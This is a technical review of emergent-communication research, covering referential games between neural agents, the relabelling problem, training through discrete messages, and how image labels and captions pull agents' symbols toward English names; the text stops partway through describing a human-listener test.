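# Emergent communication grounded in annotated images: what agents learn from labels and captions without talking to people

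## What is a referential game, and what would it mean to ground one in images?

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks, called agents, develop their own signalling system because messages help them earn a shared reward. The agents begin with arbitrary symbols and play a cooperative game many thousands of times until they settle on a protocol, which maps situations to messages and messages to actions. Some researchers study these protocols for clues to the origins of language. Others hope to build machines that talk with people, but a protocol can work perfectly between two agents and still be unintelligible to anyone else.

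One way around the difficulty is to use images that people have already annotated with class labels, captions or other human language. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, combined a game between two agents with training on image labels. Lee, Cho, Weston and Kiela (2018) used captions in two languages. The agents in both studies learned without conversing with a person.

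### Lewis's signalling game

The game derives from the work of the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) took up an old problem. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, but people could hardly have agreed on the first conventions without already having a language. Bertrand Russell doubted that "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" ever met to agree on what to call a cow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis addressed the problem with a theory of convention that requires no agreement, explicit or tacit.

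Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives the game in its standard form. Nature picks one of N states of the world. A sender observes the state and sends one of N signals. A receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, picks one of N acts. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. When the sender's and receiver's rules together always produce the correct act, the pair has what Lewis called a signalling system.

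Players can also get stuck in an equilibrium where they communicate nothing. The sender sends the same signal in every state, and the receiver ignores it and always chooses the act that suits the most probable state. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. With three or more states, players can also get stuck communicating only partly, with one signal covering two states. Skyrms reports that in mathematical models of evolution, almost every starting population reaches a signalling system if there are two equally probable states, but this is no longer true with three states, or with two unequally probable ones.

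### The version with images

A referential game puts images in place of states and pointing in place of acts. The sender becomes a speaker and the receiver a listener. In the version that Lazaridou and colleagues used for their label study, one round goes like this:

1. A program draws two images at random and makes one of them the target. The other is the distractor.
2. The speaker receives both images and knows which is the target.
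3. The speaker sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100.
4. The listener receives the symbol and the two images, in random order, and picks one.
5. If the listener picks the target, both agents earn 1. If not, both earn 0.

The random order stops the speaker from signalling "first" or "second". Referential success is the share of games in which the listener picks the target. A listener that ignored the message would be right half the time, so the baseline is 50%.

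Other versions are harder. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, hid the distractors from the speaker, gave the listener 127 of them, and allowed messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. In both designs the agents received each photograph as a list of numbers from a vision network already trained on photographs, so they had to learn to communicate about images but not to process them.

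Psychologists run similar games with people, using signals that "already have a conventionally recognized meaning" (*Reasoning in Reference Games*), whereas the agents' signals start without one.

### Why success leaves meaning open

Take a world with two images, a cat and a car, and two symbols, 1 and 2.

| Pairing | Cat is target: speaker sends | Car is target: speaker sends | Listener's choice on 1 | Listener's choice on 2 | Success |
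|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 1 | 2 | cat | car | 100% |
| Protocol B | 2 | 1 | car | cat | 100% |
| Speaker from A, listener from B | 1 | 2 | car | cat | 0% |

Protocols A and B earn the same reward. A perfect score shows that the speaker and listener agree on a convention, but not which one. A newcomer who guesses the wrong convention fails every time.

The same holds for any number of symbols. Let *s* be the speaker's rule, *r* the listener's rule, and π any reshuffling of the K symbols. Suppose the speaker sends π(*s*(*x*)) in situation *x*, and the listener undoes the reshuffle before applying *r*. The listener then picks *r*(π⁻¹(π(*s*(*x*)))) = *r*(*s*(*x*)), the same image as before. There are K! reshufflings: 2 for two symbols, 3,628,800 for ten, and roughly 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for a hundred. (If the speaker uses only *m* of the K symbols, only K!/(K − *m*)! of the resulting protocols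 differ in play, but that is still 9,900 for two symbols out of a hundred.) Since they all earn the same reward, more training on that reward gives the agents no reason to prefer the protocol in which symbol 37 works like the English word "dog".

The symbols do have meaning, though. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish two kinds of signal content. A signal has informational content if it changes the probabilities of states of the world. For example, under protocol A, symbol 1 raises the probability that the cat is the target from one half to one. A signal has functional content if its link to some state helps keep the two players' behaviour stable, because they benefit from acting on it. Symbols in a working protocol have both kinds of content, but no tie to the words of people outside the game.

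The agents may not divide up the world as English does, so matching each symbol to a word such as "cat" may not be enough to translate their language. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) gave a pair of agents only two symbols, and the agents still came close to solving the game. Inspection of the speaker's weights showed that it chose symbols by comparing low-level features rather than by naming objects, using rules along the lines of "send 1 if the target has the higher value on feature 3".

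If the feature is brightness, and a car is brighter than a cat but darker than a lamp, then the car is "1" beside the cat and "2" beside the lamp, so it has no fixed symbol. The researchers found that agents with two symbols used both in this inconsistent way in all three image sets, while agents with a hundred symbols used at most 5% of them this way. The researchers conceded that people also use relative words (the Mona Lisa is "the smiling one" beside a frowning face, but not beside a grin), but objected that a code like this is useless outside the game.

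### Learning through a discrete message

A neural network normally learns by calculating how a small change in each of its weights would change its error, then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. A discrete message interrupts this calculation because the speaker computes a probability for each symbol and draws one, and the drawn symbol can't change by a small amount. Researchers have two main ways of training the speaker despite this.

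The REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes messages more probable when they earn a reward. Suppose the speaker, given the cat, has a 60% chance of sending symbol 1 and a 40% chance of sending symbol 2. If it sends 2 and the listener picks the cat, the rule shifts the speaker's weights to make symbol 2 more probable for similar inputs. The shift is proportional to R × ∇ log *p*(*m*), where R is the reward, *p*(*m*) is the probability of the message sent, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. Averaged over many games, these shifts point in the direction that raises the expected reward, which makes them unbiased, but each one is very noisy because a whole round yields a single number. A common remedy is to subtract the running average of past rewards from R, so that a failure makes the message less probable.

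The noise gets worse with long messages, because 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow some 10⁵⁶ full-length messages. Havrylov and Titov therefore turned to the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. For each symbol in the vocabulary, the computer takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The speaker sends the symbol with the highest total, which is equivalent to drawing one at random from the speaker's probabilities. The same totals also give a smooth blend of symbols, perhaps nine parts symbol 1 to one part symbol 2. To adjust the weights, the computer treats the blend as if it had been the message. Because a blend can change by small amounts, the listener's error passes back into the speaker's weights.

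The resulting estimate is biased, because it is calculated for a message that the listener never received. Even so, in Havrylov and Titov's experiments, REINFORCE typically needed five times as many updates and did better only when messages were one symbol long. When agents trained by sending the blend itself, without the discrete step, their success fell by up to 20% when they had to switch to real symbols at test time.

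Neither method addresses the relabelling problem, because both only train the agents to succeed more often. REINFORCE uses only whether the listener's guess was right, so in principle a person could be the listener, whereas the Gumbel-softmax method requires a network because it calculates gradients backwards through the listener.

### What "grounding" can mean

Researchers propose to solve these problems by grounding the agents' language, but they use the word "grounding" for different things. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observe that in language technology it covers almost any linking of text to data or images. In cognitive science it means the process by which two partners establish the shared information they need to communicate.

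A symbol has perceptual grounding if it corresponds to anything in the images. It has conventional grounding if the agents use it with the meaning that a human language community gives it. In interactive grounding, conversation partners check whether they have understood each other and repair any misunderstanding. Chandu and colleagues call this dynamic grounding and contrast it with static grounding, in which a system takes the common ground as given in its data and only has to look things up correctly.

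The Talking Heads experiment, which the computer scientist Luc Steels and his collaborators ran from 1999, shows how far perceptual grounding can go without conventional grounding. Pairs of robots with movable cameras, which started with no words or concepts, looked at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. The speaker chose a shape and uttered a word, and the listener turned its camera towards the shape it took the word to refer to (Steels, 2015, *The Talking Heads experiment*). If the listener was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right shape and both adjusted their lexicons.

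*Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, reports that the robots played 400,000 games in the first four months and produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts. They regularly used a core of about 100 words. A robot might say "malewina" for something high up, at the extreme left and not very red. The meaning came entirely from the camera, and no English speaker would have known the word.

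The robots' pointing was a rudimentary form of interactive grounding, and their early language depended on it. Steels and colleagues found that when a robot had been knocked out of alignment and pointed at the wrong shapes, the false feedback destroyed the existing communication system. In simulations, a lexicon that had already formed survived unreliable pointing much better.

### What annotations record

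Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn, a brown one chasing a ball and a white one asleep. A class label in the style of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them, would be "dog". It gives the conventional name for a kind of thing, and would be the same for either dog, whatever picture was beside it. A caption might read "a brown dog runs after a ball while another sleeps". It adds attributes, relations, grammar and the writer's judgement about what was worth mentioning, but the writer was not trying to help anyone choose between pictures.

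A referring expression, such as "the sleeping one", comes closest to the agents' own task. People produced the expressions in the ReferItGame collection while playing a similar game, in which one player had to identify an object in a real scene for another. The wording therefore depends on the alternatives: "dog" would be true of the sleeping dog but would not distinguish it from other dogs. Processing the expressions can easily remove some of the information that identifies the object. When Lazaridou and colleagues prepared ReferItGame data for their pilot study, they removed the spatial information, cut the phrases down to single words, and kept the words that people had applied to the target but not to the distractor.

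All of these can supply conventional grounding because they pair human words with particular images, which singles out one protocol among the K! equivalents. Human text without images cannot do this. Havrylov and Titov considered training a speaker to produce messages with the statistics of natural language, but pointed out that the word "red" might still not refer to red. Annotations cannot supply interactive grounding, because they only record what somebody wrote, and an agent that misreads one gets no reply.

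### Why the agents talked to each other

In 2016, researchers usually trained conversational systems on large amounts of text. Lazaridou and colleagues accepted that this teaches statistical associations between words, but argued that it misses the purpose of words, which is to coordinate with others and make things happen. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, went further and said that an agent understands language only when it can use it to accomplish goals in its environment. On that view, a high score on a fixed set of texts measures the wrong thing. Years later, large language models learned to hold a conversation largely from text, which makes the argument look weaker now than it did in 2016.

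The natural partner for an agent learning English would be an English speaker, but that person would have to act at every step of training. The agents in the pilot study needed about 16,000 games before they communicated effectively at all, and a person playing the listener would have spent most of those games guessing at meaningless messages. Scripted partners avoid that problem, but somebody has to write the scripts. Gauthier and Mordatch accepted this as an interim measure, proposing to place learners among fixed-language agents that speak a simplified, pre-programmed English. They expected human partners to become extremely effective once the learning algorithms had improved.

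Lazaridou and colleagues had the agents play with each other instead of with people, which takes very few resources per game but leaves out the only participant who would know English. The later label study opens with a passage from Ted Chiang's *Story of Your Life*, in which a linguist explains that recordings will not teach anyone an alien language and that somebody will have to talk with an alien. The agents do talk, but only with each other, so they can't learn English from a native speaker as the linguist hopes to learn the alien language.

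Steels compared his robots to two-year-old twins, who play mostly with each other and develop a private language. He wrote that the more people joined in, the more the robots' language would resemble a human one. Visitors to the experiment's website could teach the robots words. Lazaridou and colleagues cited the Talking Heads experiment as a precedent for their worry that agents would "drift" into a language of their own.

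They took their proposed remedy from AlphaGo, a program that had just reached master level at the board game Go by learning first from records of human games and then from playing against itself. Similarly, a speaker might learn word patterns from text and a listener might learn to match names to pictures, while the two went on playing the referential game. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a Go program only has to win, while these agents are also supposed to talk to people. If they abandon human habits, they can still win the referential game but move further from that goal.

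## Do agents that only play the game invent words for things?

Lazaridou and colleagues first let their agents play the referential game without labels to see whether a symbol would come to work like a noun, standing for one kind of thing in any picture. The agents soon won nearly every game, and their symbols matched human categories better than chance. But when Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment in *How agents see things* (2018), their agents also won games in which random noise replaced the images.

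### The photographs and the two speakers

The researchers used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, which psychologists had sorted into 20 categories, such as mammal and weapon. They took 100 photographs of each concept from ImageNet. The two images in a game always showed different concepts, so the agents never had to tell one dog from another.

The vision network was VGG. In some runs the agents received its final output, which has one number for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. In others they received the 4,096 numbers of an earlier layer (the "fc", or fully connected, features). Human labels shaped the numbers in both cases, because VGG had learned from photographs that people had labelled.

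The researchers built two kinds of speaker. Both first compress each image to 50 numbers. The "agnostic" speaker joins the two images' numbers into one list and calculates a score for every symbol from the whole list. It has to learn that, say, the third number of each image measures the same feature. The "informed" speaker has 20 filters that process the two images' values one feature at a time, so it can easily learn to compare the images feature by feature. The listener represents the symbol and each image as numbers, and tends to pick the image whose numbers best match the symbol's.

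These are the results after 50,000 training games, each of them a batch of 32 image pairs:

| Speaker | Features | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Success | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | final output | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% |
| Informed | fc | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% |
| Informed | final output | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% |
| Informed | fc | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% |
| Agnostic | either | 10 or 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% |

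The informed speaker learned faster and used many more symbols. Some of those symbols might have been synonyms, so the researchers tabulated how often an informed speaker used each symbol for each pair of images and estimated how many independent patterns of use the table contained. The estimate was 50, whereas a speaker whose symbols had only one or two distinct meanings would have produced one or two patterns.

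### Purity

To find out whether the symbols followed human categories, the researchers assigned each of the 463 objects to the symbol that the speaker sent most often when that object was the target. Each symbol then had a group of objects. Purity is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group:

purity = (1/N) × Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

Here N is the number of objects and nₖⱼ is the number of objects from category *j* in the group of symbol *k*.

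Suppose there are three mammals (cow, dog, cat) and three weapons (gun, sword, bayonet), and the speaker mostly sends symbol 1 for the cow, the dog and the gun, and symbol 2 for the cat, the sword and the bayonet. Two of the three objects in each group belong to its majority category, so purity is 4/6, or 67%. Of the 20 ways to choose three objects for symbol 1, two separate the categories perfectly and score 100%, and the other 18 score 67%. A random choice would therefore average 70%, so this speaker did slightly worse than chance.

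Purity also tends to rise with the number of symbols. If each of the six objects had its own symbol, purity would be 100% whatever the speaker had learned. A fair comparison therefore needs the purity expected by chance for the same pattern of symbol use, which Lazaridou and colleagues obtained by reassigning the symbols to objects at random. Every speaker scored significantly above chance, but even at the highest purity, 46%, more than half the objects were in groups where another category was more common.

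The researchers had the impression that the agnostic speaker had roughly divided the world into living and non-living things, a distinction that some psychologists regard as the most basic in human semantics. But the speaker's choice of symbol must have depended on the distractor as well as the target, because the agents won 99% of their games with two symbols and 100% with ten. Suppose the speaker had looked only at the target, sending 1 for living things and 2 for everything else. Even with two equally large groups, the target and the distractor would fall into the same group about half the time and the listener would have to guess, so the agents would win about 75% of their games. With ten symbols, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 95%.

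### Different photographs of the same thing

When both agents see the same two photographs, they can use any detail to tell them apart, such as a bright corner. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore tried a second game in which the speaker and the listener saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. The details of a particular photograph no longer helped, and the researchers hoped the agents would have to rely on what dogs have in common.

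Purity rose in all four versions compared, but its margin over chance rose in only one, according to the printed figures. For the informed speaker with 100 symbols, the margin fell from 23 points to 21.

| Speaker and vocabulary (fc features) | Success, same → different photographs | Purity | Margin over chance, as printed | Margin over chance, probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | 100% → 100% | 41% → 45% | 23 → 21 | 18 → 21 |
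| Informed, 10 | 100% → 100% | 32% → 37% | 17 → 19 | 15 → 19 |
| Agnostic, 100 | 99% → 92% | 19% → 23% | 15 → 7 | 4 → 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 | 99% → 98% | 21% → 28% | 15 → 12 | 6 → 12 |

The printed margins for the first game look wrong. For the agnostic speaker, which used two symbols, they imply a chance purity of only 4 to 6%. But two groups can reach a purity of 21% only if the largest category holds more than 10% of the objects, and no grouping can score below that category's share, so chance purity must also be above 10%. The figures for the second game imply a more plausible chance level of 16% for two symbols. Most likely, the column for the first game gives the chance level itself instead of the margin over it. The last column of the table above corrects for this. If the correction is right, seeing different photographs improved the margin in every version by three to six points, a small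 gain but a more consistent one than the printed figures suggest.

### How the agents represent the images

Purity describes only which symbols the speaker sends. Bouchacourt and Baroni examined the numbers that the agents compress the images into. They rebuilt both games with the informed speaker, 100 symbols and fc features, and trained the agents in each game from 100 random starting points, or seeds. They expected the agents to preserve the similarities between images in VGG's features, since VGG already places photographs of the same concept close together.

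They tested this with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, which works as follows:

1. Take a set of images, in this case 4,610 that the agents had not seen in training.
2. For every pair of images, calculate how similar the two are in VGG's features, in the speaker's compressed version and in the listener's.
3. Rank the pairs, more than ten million of them, from most to least similar in each of the three.
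4. Calculate the correlation between two rankings. A score of 1 means that they have the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The method never compares the numbers themselves, so it works even though VGG describes an image with 4,096 numbers and an agent with 50. Two of the pairs whose similarity changed most show what the agents had done:

| Pair of images | Similarity in VGG's features | For the speaker | For the listener |
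|---|---|---|---|
| Two avocados | 0.82 | −0.27 | −0.59 |
| A cabin in a field and a telephone | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The two agents agree that the cabin resembles the telephone more than one avocado resembles the other, whereas in VGG's features the two avocados are more alike. Across all the pairs, the speaker and listener scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 each with VGG's features, averaged over the 96 seeds that learned the game. In the four seeds that failed, the agents stayed closer to VGG's features (0.58 and 0.42) and agreed less with each other (0.39). Learning to communicate seems to have made the agents' representations less like their input.

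To the agents, photographs of the same concept became less alike, with average similarity falling from 1.94 to 0.57 on a standardised scale. Similarity between photographs from the same broad category, such as mammals or furniture, also fell, from 0.61 to 0.30. These results count against a more favourable explanation, that the agents might have stopped distinguishing between two dogs because they never had to tell them apart, as people hear slightly different sounds as the same consonant. In that case, photographs of the same concept should have become more alike.

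The game with different photographs reduced these effects but did not remove them. The agents scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 with VGG's features. Photographs of the same concept still moved apart, though only to 1.07. Those from the same broad category moved slightly closer together, from 0.61 to 0.75. These results give some support to the idea behind the second game, but it was much harder to learn, and only 19 of the 100 seeds reached the researchers' threshold of 80% success.

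### Talking about noise

As an extreme test, Bouchacourt and Baroni took agents trained on photographs and replaced VGG's features with random numbers. The best seed from each game achieved these success rates, where guessing would give 50%:

| Agents trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
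| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents trained on different photographs did better on noise than on the game they had learned. The researchers then gave the speaker 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, switching the target the second time. In more than 99% of the pairs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed with the target. The speaker seems to have compared the two inputs and chosen a symbol based on the difference, because if it had named each input separately, the two inputs in some pairs should have had the same name.

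Given these results, neither winning the game nor purity above chance is enough to show that agents have words for things. Bouchacourt and Baroni also conclude that the agents had extracted no concept-level information, but the evidence does not quite establish this. A rule such as "send 1 if the target has the higher value on feature 3" works just as well on noise as on photographs. But if furry things tend to have high values on feature 3, the speaker will send symbol 1 for mammals more often than chance, and purity will reflect a real regularity. The agents must also have communicated some information about concepts in the second game, because they picked the right image 83% of the time when their photographs had only a concept in common.

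The noise in the test replaced the output of a network trained to recognise objects, so the agents never received any pixels. The test therefore doesn't show that they relied on pixels or other low-level details, although later papers often say it does. The best-supported finding is that the agents' symbols expressed comparisons. Since these comparisons worked without any object present, the symbols were not names for objects.

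### Why the game allows it

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that the problem lies in the game itself, even when the speaker sees only the target and so cannot compare images. In a game with one distractor, the listener has to guess only if the speaker would have sent the same message for both images. If P(*m*) is the share of images that get message *m*, this happens with probability Σ P(*m*)², which depends on the sizes of the groups but not on which images are in them. If a speaker sorted photographs at random into 100 equal piles, the listener could win 99.5% of the time, and sorting them into 100 piles by subject could do no better.

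They contrast this with a reconstruction game, in which the listener has to produce an image and loses more reward the further that image is from the original. The listener does best by producing the average of all the images that share the message, so the loss depends on how much those images differ. In that game, the best protocols give similar images the same message, provided the listener is flexible enough.

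A protocol that is possible in theory may still be hard for a network to learn, and the experiments fell between the two extremes. On drawings of coloured shapes, images with the same message varied 18% less than randomly grouped images when the agents had learned to pick out the target, and 48% less when they had learned to reconstruct it. But the agents that had learned to pick out the target found it among 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had learned to reconstruct it. On handwritten digits, messages from the reconstruction game identified the digit almost perfectly, while messages from the game of picking out the target did so much less well.

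### Closing off the shortcuts

If the game permits arbitrary codes, researchers can try to make those codes fail. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) compares the agents' solution to a hash code, which identifies an image without describing it. Mihai and Hare used Havrylov and Titov's game with 127 distractors and small photographs of ten kinds of object. They ranked all 128 images by the listener's score for how well each one matched the message. If messages only identified individual images, images of the same kind as the target would have an average rank of about 60. If messages conveyed the kind of object perfectly, it would be about 7.

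With a pretrained VGG network, the average rank was 46. When the agents learned to see from scratch, it was 57, close to a pure fingerprint. Mihai and Hare then cropped and recoloured the images separately for each agent, so that the two never saw exactly the same picture. The rank for agents learning from scratch improved to 42, about a third of the way from fingerprints to categories, but their success fell from 94% to 72%. Training the speaker to also predict how far its image had been rotated had a similar effect.

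Much of what looks like meaning in these protocols thus comes from the vision network. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) trained some vision networks to treat objects of the same colour as similar, and others to do so for size or shape. They found that these biases affected which categories the agents' messages expressed.

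Separate distortions worked better on a larger scale. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained agents on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, with 2,048 symbols and 127 distractors but no pretrained vision network. Guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The researchers ran the noise test on random images and measured how closely the symbols followed ImageNet's categories, on a scale from 0 to 1:

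| Training | Success on new photographs | Success on noise | Match with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical images, shared vision network | 92.8% | 84.7% | not significant |
| Identical images, separate vision networks | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Distorted images, shared vision network | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |
| Distorted images, separate vision networks | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |

Agents that had seen distorted images were exactly at chance on noise, but this came with lower success on photographs, as in Mihai and Hare's experiments. The second row also shows that a protocol can work on noise and still follow human categories to some extent, so success on noise does not mean that the symbols are meaningless.

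Passing that test does not mean that the symbols are words, either. When Dessì and colleagues looked at photographs that shared a symbol, some groups, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors, were easy to describe but matched no single English word. One symbol seemed to cover objects that glow in the dark. It would score poorly on a measure like purity because a lamp and a jellyfish belong to different categories, although a person could quickly learn to use it.

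Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, also found that their agents performed at chance on noise, this time with pretrained vision networks. The agents' messages were lists of 64 numbers instead of discrete symbols. To find out what the messages contained, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a list of numbers down into a few active features. One feature responded to black dogs of various breeds on white backgrounds, including a drawing of one. In a collection of photographs of places, the same feature responded to people in black clothes and killer whales against pale backgrounds, so it was at least partly detecting a combination of dark and light.

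Interpreting messages in this way takes a lot of manual work. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) say that researchers have still not studied the problem extensively, and offer an algorithm to help. It collects all the messages for images with a given attribute, such as a circle, and looks for positions where they all have the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same for every image. The algorithm can connect messages only to attributes a researcher has listed in advance, so it would find a symbol for birds on branches only if that category were on the list.

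### Faithful vision without shared words

Bouchacourt and Baroni had suggested keeping the agents' representations closer to their input. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) tried this with newer vision networks. They first confirmed the original pattern. With DinoV2, CLIP and ResNet features, the two agents' representations moved towards each other and away from the images, and agents using DinoV2 could communicate about noise.

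The researchers then added a training penalty equal to the sum of 1 minus the similarity score for each of three pairings: speaker with listener, speaker with input, and listener with input. All three scores stayed high, and the agents played as well as before. But the agents still did better than chance on noise, and they were no better at telling apart deliberately confusing pairs of images, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree.

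So an agent can represent images faithfully and still attach symbols to them unhelpfully. The penalty affects how the agents represent images but leaves the reward for communicating unchanged. It is less clear why these agents could handle noise when those of Mahaut and colleagues could not. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used discrete messages, about a thousand training photographs and one distractor, whereas the other study used 45,000 photographs and 63 distractors. Any of these differences might matter, and neither study isolates them.

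*Learning to Refer* (Künkele and Dobnik, 2025) separates seeing from naming most clearly. The agents played with computer-generated scenes of simple objects that differed in shape, size and colour. The speaker received cut-out images of all the objects, with the target first, and the listener had to find the target in the whole scene. The score was the share of the listener's attention that fell on the target's region. For comparison, the researchers also trained a listener with random messages.

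When the scene contained only two objects, the listener scored 62% with random messages and up to 96% with real ones. With five objects, eight of 30 combinations of vocabulary size and message length beat the random baseline. The hardest scenes had seven to ten objects of the same shape and size, so only the target's colour set it apart, and an English speaker could identify it with one word. Only two combinations beat the 42% baseline in these scenes, scoring 64% and 68%.

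Künkele and Dobnik then trained each network separately on English descriptions of the same scenes, such as "brown cylinder". The speaker produced a completely correct description 93% of the time, and the listener scored 95%. Both networks could therefore distinguish the colours and connect them with supplied words, but they rarely settled on words of their own. The researchers left analysing the content of the messages for later work, so even the two successful pairs may not have had a symbol for brown.

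## What does adding image labels change?

Agents may learn words that people supply even if they rarely settle on words of their own. In their 2016 pilot study, Lazaridou and colleagues expected that grounding the agents' code in natural language would be crucial for people to talk with them. In the later label study, they did this by having the speaker learn the names of objects while it played. The speaker's symbols matched English names far more often than chance. People who took the listener's place picked the right image 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

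### Playing and naming

Lazaridou and colleagues used the informed speaker, VGG's fc features and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. At each training step the speaker did one of two tasks, with equal probability:

- It played the referential game as before.
- It named a single photograph, choosing from 100 ImageNet labels. These were the names of 100 of the 463 objects in the game.

After each naming step, the computer compares the speaker's probabilities for the labels with the correct answer and adjusts the speaker's weights to make the correct label more probable. The listener takes no part in this and never receives a label, so it can learn what a symbol refers to only by playing the game.

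*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, lists combining supervised learning with self-play, in which agents learn only from playing with each other, among the approaches to grounding. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared several schedules for combining the two. They call the schedule from the label study "random updates" because chance decides which kind of training comes next.

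### How labels end the freedom to relabel

The game alone rewards protocol A (1 for the cat, 2 for the car) and protocol B (the reverse) equally. The added naming task assigns the label "cat" to symbol 1 and "car" to symbol 2. The speaker's naming error on a photograph is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. For the cat photograph, the error is about 0.11 (−ln 0.9) if the speaker follows protocol A with 90% probability, and about 2.30 (−ln 0.1) if it follows protocol B with 90% probability. Training on both tasks therefore favours protocol A.

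The same reasoning works for 100 symbols. If each has its own label, only one of the 100! relabellings gives the photographs their English names.

This only works if the speaker uses the same weights to choose labels and symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues mention sharing only the embedding layer, which compresses the images. Sharing that layer would encourage the speaker to preserve the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, but it would not determine which symbol stands for "dog". Reshuffling the symbols in the speaker's later layers and in the listener would not change how the speaker names photographs. The symbols would then match the labels about 1% of the time. The researchers found a much higher match rate, so the two tasks probably shared their output weights too.

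### What changed in the game

Naming did not get in the way of playing. The agents reached full success after 10,000 training steps, about half of which were games. The closest comparison is the same speaker without labels:

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 100% |
| Symbols used | 38 | 88 |
| Purity | 41% | 70% |
| Purity expected by chance | 23% (18% if the printed margin is right) | 33% |

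Part of the 29-point rise in purity comes from using more symbols, which raised the chance level by 10 points (or 15, by the printed figures). That leaves 14 to 19 points to attribute to the labels.

The speaker can't have achieved this just by memorising names, because 363 of the 463 objects had no label. If the researchers calculated purity over all the objects, as before, a score of 70% means that about 324 of them belonged to the most common category in their group. Even if all 100 labelled objects were among these, the other 224 were unlabelled, which is 62% of the unlabelled total. The speaker seems to have applied the names it had learned to similar objects, perhaps calling a fox a "dog".

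The researchers ran a more direct test on 632 pairs in which the target had one of the 100 labels. The speaker sent exactly the right symbol in 47% of them, compared with 1% for a random choice.

### The other 53%

In the remaining 335 or so pairs, the speaker had a correct name available but sent a different symbol. The agents were winning nearly all their games, so the listener must usually have picked the right image anyway, and the game reward gave the speaker no incentive to use the correct name. Calling an otter a "beaver" is wrong in English, but it works between two agents who both use the word that way.

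Lazaridou and colleagues do not report which symbols the speaker sent in these pairs. The speaker may simply have failed to recognise the objects. They give no score for the naming task itself, so readers cannot tell how many of the same photographs the speaker would have misnamed outside the game. If it named only about half of them correctly there too, that would be enough to explain the 53%.

Another possibility is that the speaker was still comparing images. It sees one photograph when naming an image but two when playing the game, and Bouchacourt and Baroni found that speakers trained without labels chose symbols by comparing the two. A speaker that has learned names might still do this some of the time, such as when a dog appears beside a similar animal. Researchers could test this by keeping the target and changing the distractor. A speaker that is naming the target should use the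 same symbol, while one that is comparing the images would often change it.

Playing may also have undone some of what the speaker had learned from naming. Lowe and colleagues alternated supervised training on English captions with self-play. Their agents' performance in English usually fell after each block of self-play, then rose above its earlier level after the next block of supervised training. If something similar happened in the label study, the speaker's final habits were a compromise between the two tasks.

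But self-play can also extend what an agent has learned. Lowe and colleagues showed this in a toy game with ten kinds of object and ten words, supplying the meanings of only some of the words. Agents that learned these meanings before playing found sensible uses for the other words. Agents that played first and learned the supplied meanings afterwards used different words for the same kind of object, because the new meanings clashed with the ones they had invented.

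The toy game had an unused word for every unnamed object. The label study had as many labels as symbols, so the 363 unlabelled objects had to share symbols that already had an English meaning. Extending those symbols to more objects makes the speaker's vocabulary more useful to the agents but less reliable for an English speaker.

### People in the listener's place

Lazaridou and colleagues next asked whether people could understand the symbols when the images showed none of the labelled objects. They kept the naming task but had the agents play with images from ReferItGame. Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues report in *ReferItGame* that human players described 96,654 objects in 130,525 successful games, in which a partner clicked on the right object.

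The test went as follows:

1. The researchers made 10,000 pairs by drawing two image regions at random, one as the target and one as the distractor.
2. The agents played with these pairs until they communicated perfectly, which took 15,000 training steps. The speaker used all 100 symbols.
3. For each symbol, the researchers drew three pairs in which the speaker had sent it and the listener had picked the target. Two symbols had only two such pairs, which made 298 in all.
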